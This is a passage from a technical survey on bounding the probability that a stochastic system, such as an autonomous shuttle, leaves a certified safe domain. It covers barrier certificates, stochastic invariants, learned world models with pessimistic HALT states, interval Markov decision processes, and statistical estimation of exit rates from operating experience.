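with $\alpha \ge 1$ and $0 \le \beta < 1$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the c-martingale again. With a larger $\alpha$, the condition takes account of forces that pull the system back towards the middle, such as the shuttle's steering. If $\alpha > 1$ and $\beta$ is no greater than $1 - 1/\alpha$, the bound becomes

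$$1 - (1 - V(x_0))(1 - \beta)^T$$

which never exceeds 1. It is the exit probability of an imaginary system that leaves at once with probability $V(x_0)$ and otherwise leaves with probability $\beta$ at every step.

### Where the model has to be right

The limit on the score's growth applies only to states inside $D$, so a model that is accurate only there is enough for a certificate. An exact calculation makes clear what "accurate" has to mean. It is the one that Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, use to reinterpret the older proofs. Let $u_k(x)$ be the probability that a system now in state $x$ is outside $D$ at some point in the next $k$ steps, counting the present. If $x$ is outside $D$, then $u_k(x) = 1$ for every $k$. If $x$ is inside, then $u_0(x) = 0$ and

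$$u_{k+1}(x) = \mathbb{E}[u_k(X_{t+1}) \mid X_t = x]$$

An engineer could in principle work up from $u_0$ to $u_T$ by dynamic programming. With six state variables and 100 values for each, this means covering a trillion states, so people instead look for a certificate, a function that stays at or above the exact answer at every stage. $V$ is at least $u_0$, and if $V + ck$ is at least $u_k$, the growth condition ensures that $V + c(k+1)$ is at least $u_{k+1}$.

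This calculation uses only the probabilities of steps that *start* inside $D$, so two models that assign the same probabilities to those steps give the same exit probability, even if they differ completely on steps that start outside $D$.

The step that takes the system out of $D$ also starts inside it, however, so the model must give the right probability for that step. Where the system lands outside $D$ doesn't matter, because the engineer can lower $V$ to 1 wherever it exceeds 1 and all three conditions still hold. For each state in $D$, the model then only has to give the right probabilities of moving to each other part of $D$ and of leaving.

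An omitted cause of exit makes the calculated $c$ too low. If the shuttle's model leaves out heavy snow that arrives on average once in 10,000 hours, the true value of $c$ could be higher by as much as $10^{-4}$ per hour. Over 10,000 hours this can add 1 to the bound, which makes it useless. If the model is learned from data, the proof also needs a bound on the error in the model's one-step probabilities.

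### Stochastic invariants

An *invariant* of a computer program is a constraint that holds on every possible run. Chatterjee and colleagues loosen this to a *stochastic invariant*, a constraint together with an upper bound on the probability that a run ever violates it. The constraint $x \ge 1$ in their two-variable program is an example. Staying inside $D$ is also a stochastic invariant once someone has bounded the probability of exit.

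Their simpler program changes a single number $x$ at random. The number starts at 10. While it is between 0 and 100, each step adds an amount drawn uniformly from $[-2, 1]$, so $x$ falls by 0.5 per step on average. The program stops when $x$ drops below 0. If $x$ ever exceeds 100, the amounts come from $[-1, 2]$ instead, so $x$ tends to rise and the program may never stop.

The constraint $x \le 100$ works as a stochastic invariant here. An ordinary invariant is little help because $x$ can reach any positive value. While the constraint holds, $x$ is a *ranking supermartingale*, meaning that it falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step and cannot go below zero until the program stops. This fall cannot continue forever, so the program must eventually stop or violate the constraint. The proof still needs a bound on the probability that $x$ ever exceeds 100.

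Chatterjee and colleagues state that this probability is less than $10^{-5}$. An exponential certificate gives a far smaller figure. Let

$$V(x) = e^{\theta(x - 100)}$$

for some positive $\theta$. This is never negative, and it is more than 1 when $x$ exceeds 100. One step multiplies its expected value by the average of $e^{\theta u}$ over all $u$ from $-2$ to 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}[V(X_{t+1}) \mid X_t = x] = V(x)\,\frac{e^{\theta} - e^{-2\theta}}{3\theta}$$

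The fraction is at most 1 for every $\theta$ up to about 1.54, so $V$ is a supermartingale for as long as $x$ stays between 0 and 100. The largest permitted $\theta$ gives the lowest starting score. The probability that $x$ ever exceeds 100 is therefore at most

$$V(10) = e^{-1.54 \times 90} \approx 6 \times 10^{-61}$$

This bound is at most about five times the true probability. No step can take $x$ more than 1 above 100, so the score when $x$ crosses 100 is at most $e^{1.54}$, or about 4.7.

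A bound of $10^{-5}$ is enough to show that one run of the program will almost certainly stop, but it gives less assurance for a system that operates on a large scale. If a fleet makes a million trips, each with a $10^{-5}$ bound on the probability of exit, the bounds guarantee only that the expected number of exits is at most ten.

The general method that Chatterjee and colleagues propose uses a *repulsing supermartingale*. This is a function that starts below zero, is zero or more wherever the constraint fails, and falls on average by at least $\varepsilon$ per step, so that the system tends to drift away from the states it should avoid. Suppose that the function starts at $-m$ and changes by at most $k$ in any step. Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a supermartingale with bounded steps can climb, then gives

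$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le e^{-\varepsilon m/(k+\varepsilon)^2}\,\frac{\gamma^{\lceil m/k \rceil}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = e^{-\varepsilon^2/(2(k+\varepsilon)^2)}$$

For the random walk, the function $2(x - 100)$ starts at $-180$, and each step lowers it by 1 on average and changes it by at most 4. If each pass through the program's loop counts as one step, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%. This bound is much weaker than the exponential certificate's because the formula uses only the average drift and the largest possible step, while the exponential certificate uses the whole distribution of steps.

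Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs*, automated the search for exponential certificates. In one example, a tortoise and a hare race to position 100. The tortoise starts at 40 and moves one unit per round, while the hare starts at 0 and either jumps two units or rests, with equal probability. Their method finds the best function of the form $e^{ax + by + d}$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two positions, and proves that the hare wins with probability at most $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. To win, the hare must jump in at least 50 of the first 59 rounds. The probability of this is about $2.6 \times 10^{-8}$, so the bound is less than six times the true value. On some other programs, they report bounds thousands of orders of magnitude smaller than earlier ones.

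Stochastic invariants also support proofs about behaviour that never ends. A specification is *shift-invariant* if removing the first part of a run never changes whether the run satisfies it, as with "the shuttle always returns to its depot again". According to *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025), every such specification has a stochastic invariant that gives a lower bound on the probability that a run satisfies it, though this invariant may still be hard to find.

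### How computers find certificates

An engineer usually chooses the form of the function, such as a polynomial of degree six, and a computer finds the coefficients. This is hard because each condition has to hold at infinitely many states.

For polynomials, the standard solution is a *sum-of-squares program*. A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative anywhere, and a computer can search for such a sum efficiently by convex optimisation. In the lane example with $V(x) = (x/20)^2$, the growth condition requires that

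$$V(x) + 0.01 - \mathbb{E}[V(X_{t+1}) \mid X_t = x] = \frac{3x^2}{1600}$$

should not be negative, and the right-hand side is already a square. When a condition has to hold only inside $D$, the program describes $D$ by a polynomial $s(x)$ that is zero or more there. It then looks for a sum of squares $\xi(x)$ such that the expression minus $\xi(x)s(x)$ is also a sum of squares.

The search for $V$ and $\beta$ is no longer convex if $\alpha$ must be chosen at the same time, so Santoyo and colleagues try many values of $\alpha$ and keep the best result. They also use certificates to design controllers. They alternate between searching for a certificate with the controller fixed and searching for a controller with the certificate fixed, until the bound reaches a target. An engineer could use the same approach to choose steering that makes exits less likely.

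If the function and all the constraints are linear, the search for a repulsing supermartingale reduces to a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Chatterjee and colleagues solve several of these programs with different limits on the step size and keep the lowest bound. If the computer must also find the constraints, the inequalities become quadratic and the problem is much harder.

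Neural networks can represent more complicated certificates. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) describes a method that trains a network on samples of the system's dynamics and then formally checks the certificate's conditions. The checker uses interval bound propagation, which bounds the network's outputs over a small box of states. The method can handle systems with trigonometric functions or neural controllers, which many older techniques cannot. Poor training may produce a network that fails the check or gives a weak bound, but it cannot produce a false guarantee if the checker is correct.

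The check is also the main limit on the size of system that can be verified. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) reports that SMT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula has a solution, don't scale to large neural networks. Methods that divide the state space into cells don't scale to many state variables. With ten cells per variable, six variables require a million cells and twelve require a trillion.

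### How tight the bounds are in practice

Santoyo and colleagues tested their method on a simple population model with two variables, over only two time steps. They compared each certified bound with the exit frequency in simulations:

| Noise level | Simulated exit frequency | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 5.1% | 34.2% |
| 0.3 | 11.8% | 57.4% |

The bounds are five to twelve times too high, even with degree-eight polynomials. An operator who relied on them might reject a system that was safe enough.

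Chen and colleagues looked for a cause of such slack and found that the older conditions restrict $V$ outside $D$ more than the proof requires. They replaced the excess requirements with a single weaker inequality. In their main benchmark, a number starts at $-0.9$ and is multiplied at each step by a random factor between $-1.5$ and $0.5$. It must stay between $-1$ and $1$ for 50 steps. The exact probability of failure is 23.2%, including a 19.4% chance of leaving the range on the first step.

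The new conditions lower the best bound only from 59.0% to 58.9%. They help more when $\alpha$ is badly chosen. At $\alpha = 1.01$, for example, they lower the bound from 74% to 59%. In a second benchmark, they did not improve on the best existing bound. The change therefore makes the search more reliable, but most of the gap between 23% and 59% must have another cause, such as the limited degree of the polynomials.

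The same paper also certifies a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target before leaving the safe region. For a shuttle, the target could be the depot at the end of a trip. In the benchmark, the true probability is 77.1%, and the certified lower bound rises from 20.3% with polynomials of degree 2 to 60.8% with degree 14.

A loose upper bound leaves the operator unsure whether the system is dangerous or the certificate is poor. A *lower* bound on the exit probability would help settle this, and Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025) give conditions for one in *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*. Earlier conditions of this type required a function with a limited range over every state the system could reach in one step. A Gaussian push can in theory move the shuttle any distance, and only constant polynomials have a limited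 range over all distances. Xue and colleagues remove this requirement, so sum-of-squares programs can search for lower bounds on the exit probability of such systems too.

### Conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient

Most of these conditions are only sufficient. If a computer finds a certificate, the bound holds, but a failed search might mean that no certificate of this type exists even though the system is safe. For a class of systems that move continuously under random disturbances, *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026) gives conditions that are also necessary.

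The certificate is now a function $v(x, t)$ of both the state and the length of the horizon, and it serves as an upper bound on the probability of leaving $D$ within time $t$. To show that this probability is at most $\epsilon$ for a horizon $T$, the function has to satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial v}{\partial t} &\ge Lv && \text{throughout } D\\
v(x, t) &\ge 1 && \text{on the edge of } D\\
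v(x, 0) &\ge 0 && \text{throughout } D\\
v(x, T) &\le \epsilon && \text{for every permitted starting state}
\end{aligned}
$$

where $Lv$ is the expected rate at which $v$ changes as the state moves, with $t$ held fixed. Xue proves that any such function guarantees the bound. Conversely, if the true exit probability is strictly below $\epsilon$ for every starting state, a polynomial that meets the conditions must exist.

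The exact exit probability is the natural candidate, but a polynomial cannot approximate it closely everywhere because at $t = 0$ it jumps from 0 inside $D$ to 1 on the boundary. Xue instead uses the exit probability for a slightly longer horizon, which is smooth, and adds a small term that grows with time. All the conditions then hold with a small margin, so a polynomial close enough to this function also satisfies them. If polynomials also describe the system's dynamics and the regions involved, a sum-of-squares program of high enough degree will find a certificate.

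Nobody knows in advance what polynomial degree is needed to prove a given bound. In Xue's first test, a particle moves at random between $-1$ and 1, starting within 0.1 of the centre. It leaves within one unit of time with a probability of up to 63.4%. Xue tried to certify four upper bounds $\epsilon$ on this probability, 80%, 70%, 66% and 63%. Polynomials of degree 4 and 6 certified only the 80% bound, those of degree 8 to 14 also certified 70%, and degree 16 also certified 66%. No degree certified 63%, because that bound is false. Someone who had stopped at degree 6 could not have told whether the 66% bound was false or needed a higher degree.

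The theorem also requires random disturbances to act on the state in every direction at every point of $D$. Common vehicle models don't meet this requirement because random forces act directly on the speed and affect the position only through it. One of Santoyo and colleagues' test systems has this structure. Their sufficient conditions still apply to it, but Xue's guarantee that a certificate exists does not.

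The amount of computation required is another limit. A polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ state variables and time has $\binom{n+d+1}{n+1}$ coefficients. The particle's polynomial, with one state variable and degree 16, has 153. A shuttle model with six state variables would need 50,388 even at degree 12, plus those of the extra polynomials in the sum-of-squares program. It would probably be better for an operator to prove separate certificates for the shuttle's lane position and its speed, with two or three variables each, and add the bounds. This works only if each small model accounts for the worst-case effect of the variables it omits.

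## Can a learned world model bound the chance of leaving the region where it is valid?

A barrier certificate requires a model of how the system moves, and for many systems that model is learned from data. Using a learned model to calculate $q$, the bound on the chance of leaving the certified domain $D$, looks circular because nobody trusts the model outside $D$.

A learned world model can bound the chance of leaving the region $D$ where it is valid, because the stopped-process proof uses the model only up to the first exit. The model must still predict the steps that leave $D$ with only a small error.

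Suppose that at every state in $D$ the model's probabilities for the next step are within $\alpha$ of the true ones in *total variation*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Imagine running the real shuttle and the model side by side from the same state. One can match their random choices so that they agree at each step with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, as long as they have agreed so far. They therefore diverge within $T$ steps with probability at most $\alpha T$, and

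$$\Pr_{\text{real}}(\text{exit by } T) \le \Pr_{\text{model}}(\text{exit by } T) + \alpha T$$

If an operator wants a $q$ of $10^{-4}$ per hour, model error must add less than $10^{-4}$ per hour. At ten steps per second, this requires $\alpha$ to be below about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ per step.

### What the data leaves out

A model learned from recordings can fail this test without showing any sign of it. Suppose a flood closes one of the certified streets once every 20,000 hours on average, and the training data covers 2,000 hours. The data has a 90% chance of containing no flood. If it contains none, a model fitted to it may predict every ordinary trip well but assign floods a probability of zero, even though the shuttle has a 39% chance of meeting one in its first 10,000 hours.

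A changed road layout causes a different problem, because once the council moves a junction, the old recordings are no longer evidence about that street, however many there are. The model's one-step probabilities, which were right when the engineer checked them, are now wrong at states the engineer has marked as well understood.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that many machine learning methods tend to be confidently wrong in novel situations, and they require a world model to represent its own uncertainty and the limits of where it applies. They answer the objection that no world model can be accurate enough by arguing that every strategy for making AI safe relies on some beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This argument is a good reason to write down an assumption about floods, but it doesn't supply their probability. If the model allows a flood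 at any step without limiting its probability, the worst-case probability of exit is 1.

### Known states and one state for everything else

Researchers have worked on partly known worlds for decades in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial which actions earn the most reward. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) describes an algorithm called E3, for "explicit explore or exploit". The algorithm operates in a *Markov decision process*, a finite set of states in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action.

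A state becomes *known* once the program has tried every action there often enough to estimate those probabilities accurately. The program then builds a model that copies the known states but redirects every transition out of them to a single extra state, which has no exit and always gives zero reward. Rewards in this world are never negative, so any rule for choosing actions (a *policy*) earns at least as much in reality as in the model, apart from estimation error.

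The known states correspond to $D$, and the probability of reaching the extra state is the probability of exit. Kearns and Singh prove that, from any known state, either some policy earns nearly the best possible return according to the model of the known states, or some policy has a substantial chance of soon reaching an unknown state, where the program can learn something.

The proof splits runs by whether they leave the known states, much as the bound $T(p + qr)$ splits harm at the first exit. Suppose the best policy for the shuttle averages £80 a day, no day can earn more than £100, and no policy averages more than £70 a day in the model. Days on which the best policy stays among known states contribute at most £70 to its average, so the other days contribute at least £10. Since none of those other days earns more than £100, they must make up at least 10% of all days.

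E3 looks for the policy *most* likely to leave, in order to explore. It works backwards from the last step, with a reward attached only to the extra state. The same calculation with the sign of the reward reversed finds the policy least likely to leave, which is what a shuttle operator would want.

The reward assigned to the unknown matters a great deal. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) uses almost the same construction but gives the extra state the highest possible reward. The program then needs no explicit choice between exploring and exploiting. It follows the best policy for this optimistic model, and either achieves a near-optimal return or has a good chance of trying something unknown. A shuttle that learned this way would drive into its first snowstorm because its model assigns the highest reward to unfamiliar conditions.

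Both papers show that the experience required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the amount is still enormous. With 100 states, a horizon of 100 steps, payoffs between 0 and 1 and an error tolerance of 0.1, the R-max formula requires about $6.4 \times 10^{16}$ trials of one action in one state before that entry counts as known. At ten trials per second, this would take 200 million years. Anyone who uses the algorithm in practice will run far fewer trials, so the proof will no longer apply.

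*Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2021) extends E3 with a policy for returning to known states. The program has a limit on damage and other harm. It explores unknown states until it risks exceeding that limit, then switches to an escape policy that returns to known states as quickly as possible. Bossens and Bishop choose this policy for the worst set of transition probabilities consistent with the data. Where there is no data, someone must use prior knowledge to rule out the worst possibilities, because no policy can guarantee escape if every action might fail to bring the program closer to known states. The escape policy is meant to lower $r$, and its success depends on assumptions about what happens outside $D$.

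### The HALT state

E3 and R-max gather new data as they go. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) covers the case where the program has only a fixed set of recordings, such as those a shuttle company might have from its human drivers. A detector labels a pair of state and action as known if someone can guarantee that the learned model's next-step probabilities are within $\alpha$ of the truth. A pair for which the model is right but nobody can show it counts as unknown, just as a certified domain excludes conditions where the system may be safe but nobody has shown it.

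Any unknown pair leads to an absorbing state called HALT, which pays the lowest possible reward for ever. The planner then looks for the best policy in this pessimistic model. Let $R$ be the largest reward or penalty per step, and let $\gamma$ be a discount factor, by which rewards lose value at every step. If the model has the right starting states, the value $J$ of any policy satisfies

$$
\begin{aligned}
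J_{\text{model}} &\le J_{\text{real}} + \frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha\\
J_{\text{model}} &\ge J_{\text{real}} - \frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha - \frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\tau$ is the time at which the policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real world. Discounting by $\gamma$ is equivalent to ending each run with probability $1 - \gamma$ after every step, so $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]$ is the probability that the policy reaches unknown territory before the run ends. It is an exit probability.

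This exit term appears only in the second inequality. The first inequality matters more for safety, because it means that a policy that does well in the model does nearly as well in reality. It needs no exit term because the model already treats every exit as the worst possible outcome, which amounts to setting $r = 1$. The exit term in the second inequality accounts for what this caution can lose. If the best real policy has to cross an unknown region, the model undervalues it and the planner may choose something worse.

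Keeping the error term small also requires a very small $\alpha$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, runs last about 100 steps on average, and an $\alpha$ of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ adds an error equal to 1% of the largest possible total reward.

HALT protects the system only if its reward is the worst available. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar construction but ends the run with a reward of zero, which works as a penalty where other rewards are positive. If most rewards were negative, as they would be for a shuttle penalised for every minute of delay, a planner could improve its score by leaving the region where the model is valid.

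Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated walking and running robots, with five sets of recordings for each. It had the best average score in 12 of the 20 combinations, while the next best method led in 5. On one set of recordings from a one-legged hopper, it scored 3,642, against 2,774 for the best earlier method. A planner that used the learned model without HALT did fairly well at first, but on three of the four robots its performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of improvement, which suggests the planner had learned to exploit errors in the model. The scores are rewards, so they don't measure how often a policy reached unknown states.

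The detector in these experiments is also weaker than the one in the theorem. It trains four neural networks on the same recordings and labels a pair as unknown if their predictions differ by more than a threshold that the researchers tune. If the recordings show only dry streets, the networks will agree with each other there and none will predict a flood. The planner then never simulates a flood, so the penalty for HALT has no effect on that risk. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its definition of "known" requires the true probability of a flood to be within $\alpha$ of the model's figure, and agreement between the networks can't establish that it is.

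### Keeping a robot where the model's error is small

Knuth and colleagues keep the robot inside their trusted domain without using a probability of exit. The model's error there is at most $\epsilon$, so their planner aims only for points at least $\epsilon$ from the edge, and even the largest error leaves the robot inside.

Small errors can add up over many steps, so at each step the controller computes the action that, according to the model, would bring the robot exactly back to its plan. The model may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$ each time, but the errors don't accumulate. If the error bound is valid, the robot never leaves the trusted domain during the plan, and $q$ is zero.

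In a two-dimensional test, Knuth and colleagues trained a model on 9,000 points from an L-shaped region and calculated an $\epsilon$ of 0.215. Over 70 random pairs of start and goal, the robot was never more than 0.199 from its plan. When they ran the plans without the corrections, the largest deviation averaged 12.8. In the example they illustrate, the system drifted out of the trusted domain and diverged. A plan that stays inside the domain is therefore of little use without a controller that can follow it. When they kept the corrections but used a planner that ignored the domain, the largest deviation still averaged 8.7.

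The corrections require at least as many controls as state variables. A shuttle has steering, brakes and a motor, but it can't move directly sideways, so the method does not apply to it without modification.

The error bound also depends on the Lipschitz constant. Knuth and colleagues estimate it from the steepest changes in the model's error across a random sample, which had 1,000 points in this test. A patch of ice that covered one part in 100,000 of the domain would have about a 1% chance of appearing in such a sample. If it didn't appear, the estimate would be too low, and nothing in the data would show this. *Neural Barriers* (2026) adapts a learned certificate while the system runs, but its guarantee also holds only if the dynamics and trajectories satisfy the Lipschitz bounds that its designers assumed.

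### Grids with interval probabilities

Streets with pedestrians need a method that allows for chance. One option is to divide $D$ into a grid of cells and give each possible move between cells a range of probabilities, which produces an *interval Markov decision process*. *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) builds one from a model fitted by Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that estimates its own uncertainty at every point, and treats everything outside the safe set as one unsafe state. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) likewise treats all the space beyond its grid as one absorbing region. It removes the need for direct samples of the random noise, which nobody can collect if the dynamics are unknown.

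The exit probability then follows from a calculation like the exact one for barrier certificates, with the least favourable probabilities at every step. If $\mathcal{P}_i$ is the set of distributions that fit the intervals for cell $i$, and $\bar u_k(i)$ is the upper bound on the probability of exit within $k$ steps,

$$\bar u_{k+1}(i) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_i} \sum_j P(j)\,\bar u_k(j)$$

with $\bar u_k = 1$ for the state outside the grid and $\bar u_0 = 0$ for every cell.

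Suppose the shuttle's lane has only centre and edge cells, and the shuttle can leave only from the edge. At each step from the edge, the probability of leaving is between 0.1% and 0.3%, of staying at the edge between 30% and 50%, and of returning to the centre between 50% and 70%. The calculation uses the highest probability of leaving, 0.3%, and then assigns as much of the remainder as possible to staying at the edge. The centre must get at least 50%, so the edge gets 49.7%. Starting from the edge, the bound on leaving within two steps is therefore 0.3% plus 49.7% of 0.3%, or about 0.45%.

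The size of the cells strongly affects the bound, because one interval has to cover every starting point in a cell. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) bounds the probability that a system stays between $-1$ and 1 for ten steps if it starts within 0.25 of the centre. Reducing the cell width from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the guaranteed probability from 75.6% to 97.5%, which lowers the bound on the chance of exit from 24.4% to 2.5%.

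Intervals can also cover some events that are missing from the data. If the recordings contain 1,000 independent steps from a cell and none leaves the grid, the count gives an upper limit of about 0.5% on the probability of leaving, at 99% confidence. That limit includes floods and every other cause that was present while the company recorded, even if nobody thought of it. But 0.5% per step is far too high to be useful, and the limit does not cover changes made after the recording, such as a junction that the council moves next year.

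Engineers get narrower intervals by adding assumptions about how smooth the dynamics are. These assumptions can also widen the set of possible transitions. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant to work out where the system might go, and the result can include transitions that never occur in the data. This is a sensible precaution against a skid slightly larger than any on record, but a flood needs a separate allowance because it differs in kind from everything in the recordings.

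### A confidence level is not a rate

Any bound learned from data, including the error bound of Knuth and colleagues, may be false because the sample happened to be unrepresentative. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* keeps the probability of such an error separate from the probability that the system behaves properly if the result is valid.

Let $\delta$ be the probability that the method produces an invalid exit bound. Before anyone collects the data, the probability that the shuttle will leave within $T$ hours is at most

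$$\delta + qT$$

The second term grows with the horizon, while the first is there from the start. For $\delta = 1\%$ and $q = 10^{-6}$ per hour:

| Horizon (hours) | From the exit rate | From the doubt about the bound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1% | 1.0001% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 1.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1% | 11% |

Dividing the 1% by 10,000 hours and reporting a further risk of one in a million per hour would be a mistake. If the bound is false, the shuttle may leave the valid region in its first hour, so a short trip gives no protection. The bound would also be false for every other vehicle that relies on the same certificate.

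A proof with several learned parts has to divide its allowed chance of error among them. Leung and Paré (2025), in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, learn a system's energy from data and allow one chance of error for the energy and another for how the system moves. The chance of error for the whole guarantee is at most the sum of the two. Knuth and colleagues instead multiply the confidence levels for their three constants, which requires independent samples. At their confidence of 97.5% for each, multiplying leaves a 7.3% chance of error and adding the three chances of error would give 7.5%, so dropping the independence assumption loosens the bound only slightly.

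When a guarantee combines many bounds, each bound must hold with much higher confidence than the guarantee as a whole. *A Stability-Based Abstraction Framework for Reach-Avoid Control of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2024) computes $2N$ bounds from $N$ samples of noise and allows each a failure probability of $\beta/2N$, so the chance that any of them fails is at most $\beta$. The number of visits that E3 needs grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$, as does the number of samples needed for simple counts. Reducing the allowed failure probability $\delta$ from 1% to one in a million therefore takes only three times as much data, whereas certifying an exit rate ten times lower by counting takes ten times as much.

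In the two-dimensional test, Knuth and colleagues could have raised their confidence in the main Lipschitz constant from 97.5% to 99.9999% by increasing the constant by less than 1%. Confidence that is so easy to raise calls for caution. It would not mean that the chance of a hidden patch of ice was one in a million, because their $\delta$ measures the statistical error of a fitted curve. The formula for $\delta$ is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples, and it leaves out the possibility that the samples came from the wrong conditions, which for a shuttle is probably the larger risk.

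### Certificates under changing conditions

*Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (2025) observes that a common way to avoid shifts is to keep the system in states whose behaviour is known. This fails if the shift comes from a *latent variable*, which affects the system but which its sensors do not measure. On black ice, for example, the shuttle may be on a certified street at a certified speed, in a state that its recordings cover thoroughly, and still take twice as long to stop. E3 and R-max offer no protection here because they assume that the program can always observe which state it is in.

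If the hidden quantity changes slowly, the system may be able to adjust. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which sets a safety margin from past prediction errors so that the margin covers future errors with a chosen frequency. On a shuttle, the margin could widen as more passengers board and the braking distance grows. But the method needs some errors to learn from, and the first icy corner may produce only one.

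A learned certificate can satisfy its conditions on all the training data and still fail elsewhere, so another approach is to check it during operation. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) compares the certificate with the trajectories the system follows, and limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole run, however long it lasts. An alarm is therefore good evidence that the certificate no longer holds. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that it still holds, because a limit on false alarms does not limit how long an invalid certificate can go undetected. For example, a single flood would force a shuttle out of its certified domain before the monitor had any trajectory data to compare.

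A learned model can thus bound the rate of exits from causes well represented in its data, but the operator has to add the rates for other causes separately. Suppose the model predicts $4 \times 10^{-5}$ exits per hour, and river records give a flood rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour. If the operator has promised a $q$ of $10^{-4}$, this leaves $10^{-5}$, or one exit in 100,000 hours, for moved junctions and all unlisted causes. More work on the model can't show that the remaining rate is that low, so the evidence has to come from how often shuttles actually leave the domain.

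## Can the rate of leaving be estimated from operating experience?

An operator can count how often its shuttles leave the certified domain, $D$. If it has never seen an exit, it can rule out high rates but can't conclude that the rate is zero.

Suppose the shuttle leaves with the same probability $q$ in every hour, independently of other hours. The chance of seeing no exit in $n$ hours, about $e^{-qn}$, falls to 5% when $qn$ reaches about 3, so a record of $n$ hours without an exit supports, with 95% confidence, the bound

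$$q \le \frac{3}{n}$$

To support $q = 10^{-4}$ per hour, the operator needs 30,000 hours without an exit, which a fleet of 100 shuttles running twelve hours a day collects in 25 days. To support the inside bound, $p = 10^{-8}$, the operator needs 300 million hours without harm, which would take the same fleet almost 700 years. Exits are far easier to measure than harm because the operator can tolerate far more exits.

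The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test with no exits would occur at most 5% of the time. A shuttle that leaves once in 100,000 hours, a tenth as often as the bound allows, still has a 26% chance of at least one exit during the test. Establishing the same bound takes 47,000 hours in total after one exit and 170,000 after ten. The operator should choose the length of the test in advance. If it plans for 30,000 hours but extends the test to 47,000 whenever there is exactly one exit, a shuttle with a true rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

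These figures count only the exits that someone recognises. If the shuttle and its operator recognise four exits in five, the bound rises by a quarter, and the test needs 37,500 hours. To find that fraction, the operator needs an independent source, such as weather station records of when heavy snow fell on the route, but no such source exists for a condition that nobody thought to list.

### Adding what the operator already knows

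The zero-event rule leaves out everything engineers learned before the test. Bayesian inference includes it by starting from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible rates, and updating it with the test results. But few people can justify a complete distribution, and they often choose a standard one for convenience. This adds assumptions that the evidence doesn't support and that a test with few or no failures can't correct.

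Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply *conservative Bayesian inference* to road tests of self-driving cars. The assessor states only three things:

- an engineering goal $g$ for the failure rate;
- the confidence $\theta$, before road testing, that the system meets the goal;
- a lowest possible rate, set by events such as tyre failures that no software can prevent.

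Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the required bound, $b$, so the conclusion holds for all of them.

With no failures, this worst prior has only two points. It puts probability $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $g$, the worst rate that still meets the goal. The rest goes on a rate just above $b$, because a system that barely fails the requirement is the hardest to expose. A much worse system would probably have failed during the test. After $n$ failure-free miles or hours, the confidence that the rate is at most $b$ is therefore at least

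$$\frac{\theta e^{-gn}}{\theta e^{-gn} + (1-\theta)e^{-bn}}$$

Zhao and colleagues use the 2013 fatality rate for human drivers in the United States, $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile, as their bound and set a goal 100 times lower. The zero-event rule requires 275 million miles without a fatality. The conservative method requires 69 million if the assessor was 90% confident beforehand that the car met the goal, and 476 million if the assessor was only 10% confident. The two methods give the same figure when prior confidence is about 50%.

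The same formula gives these figures for the shuttle, again with goals 100 times lower than the bounds:

| Method | Hours without an exit, for $q = 10^{-4}$ | Hours without harm, for $p = 10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-event rule | 30,000 | 300 million |
| Conservative, 90% prior confidence | 7,500 | 75 million |
| Conservative, 10% prior confidence | 52,000 | 520 million |

Prior knowledge reduces the testing needed for $p$ by at most a factor of four here, which still leaves an impossible amount. For $q$, it shortens a test that was already feasible. No amount of testing can support a bound below the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below the goal.

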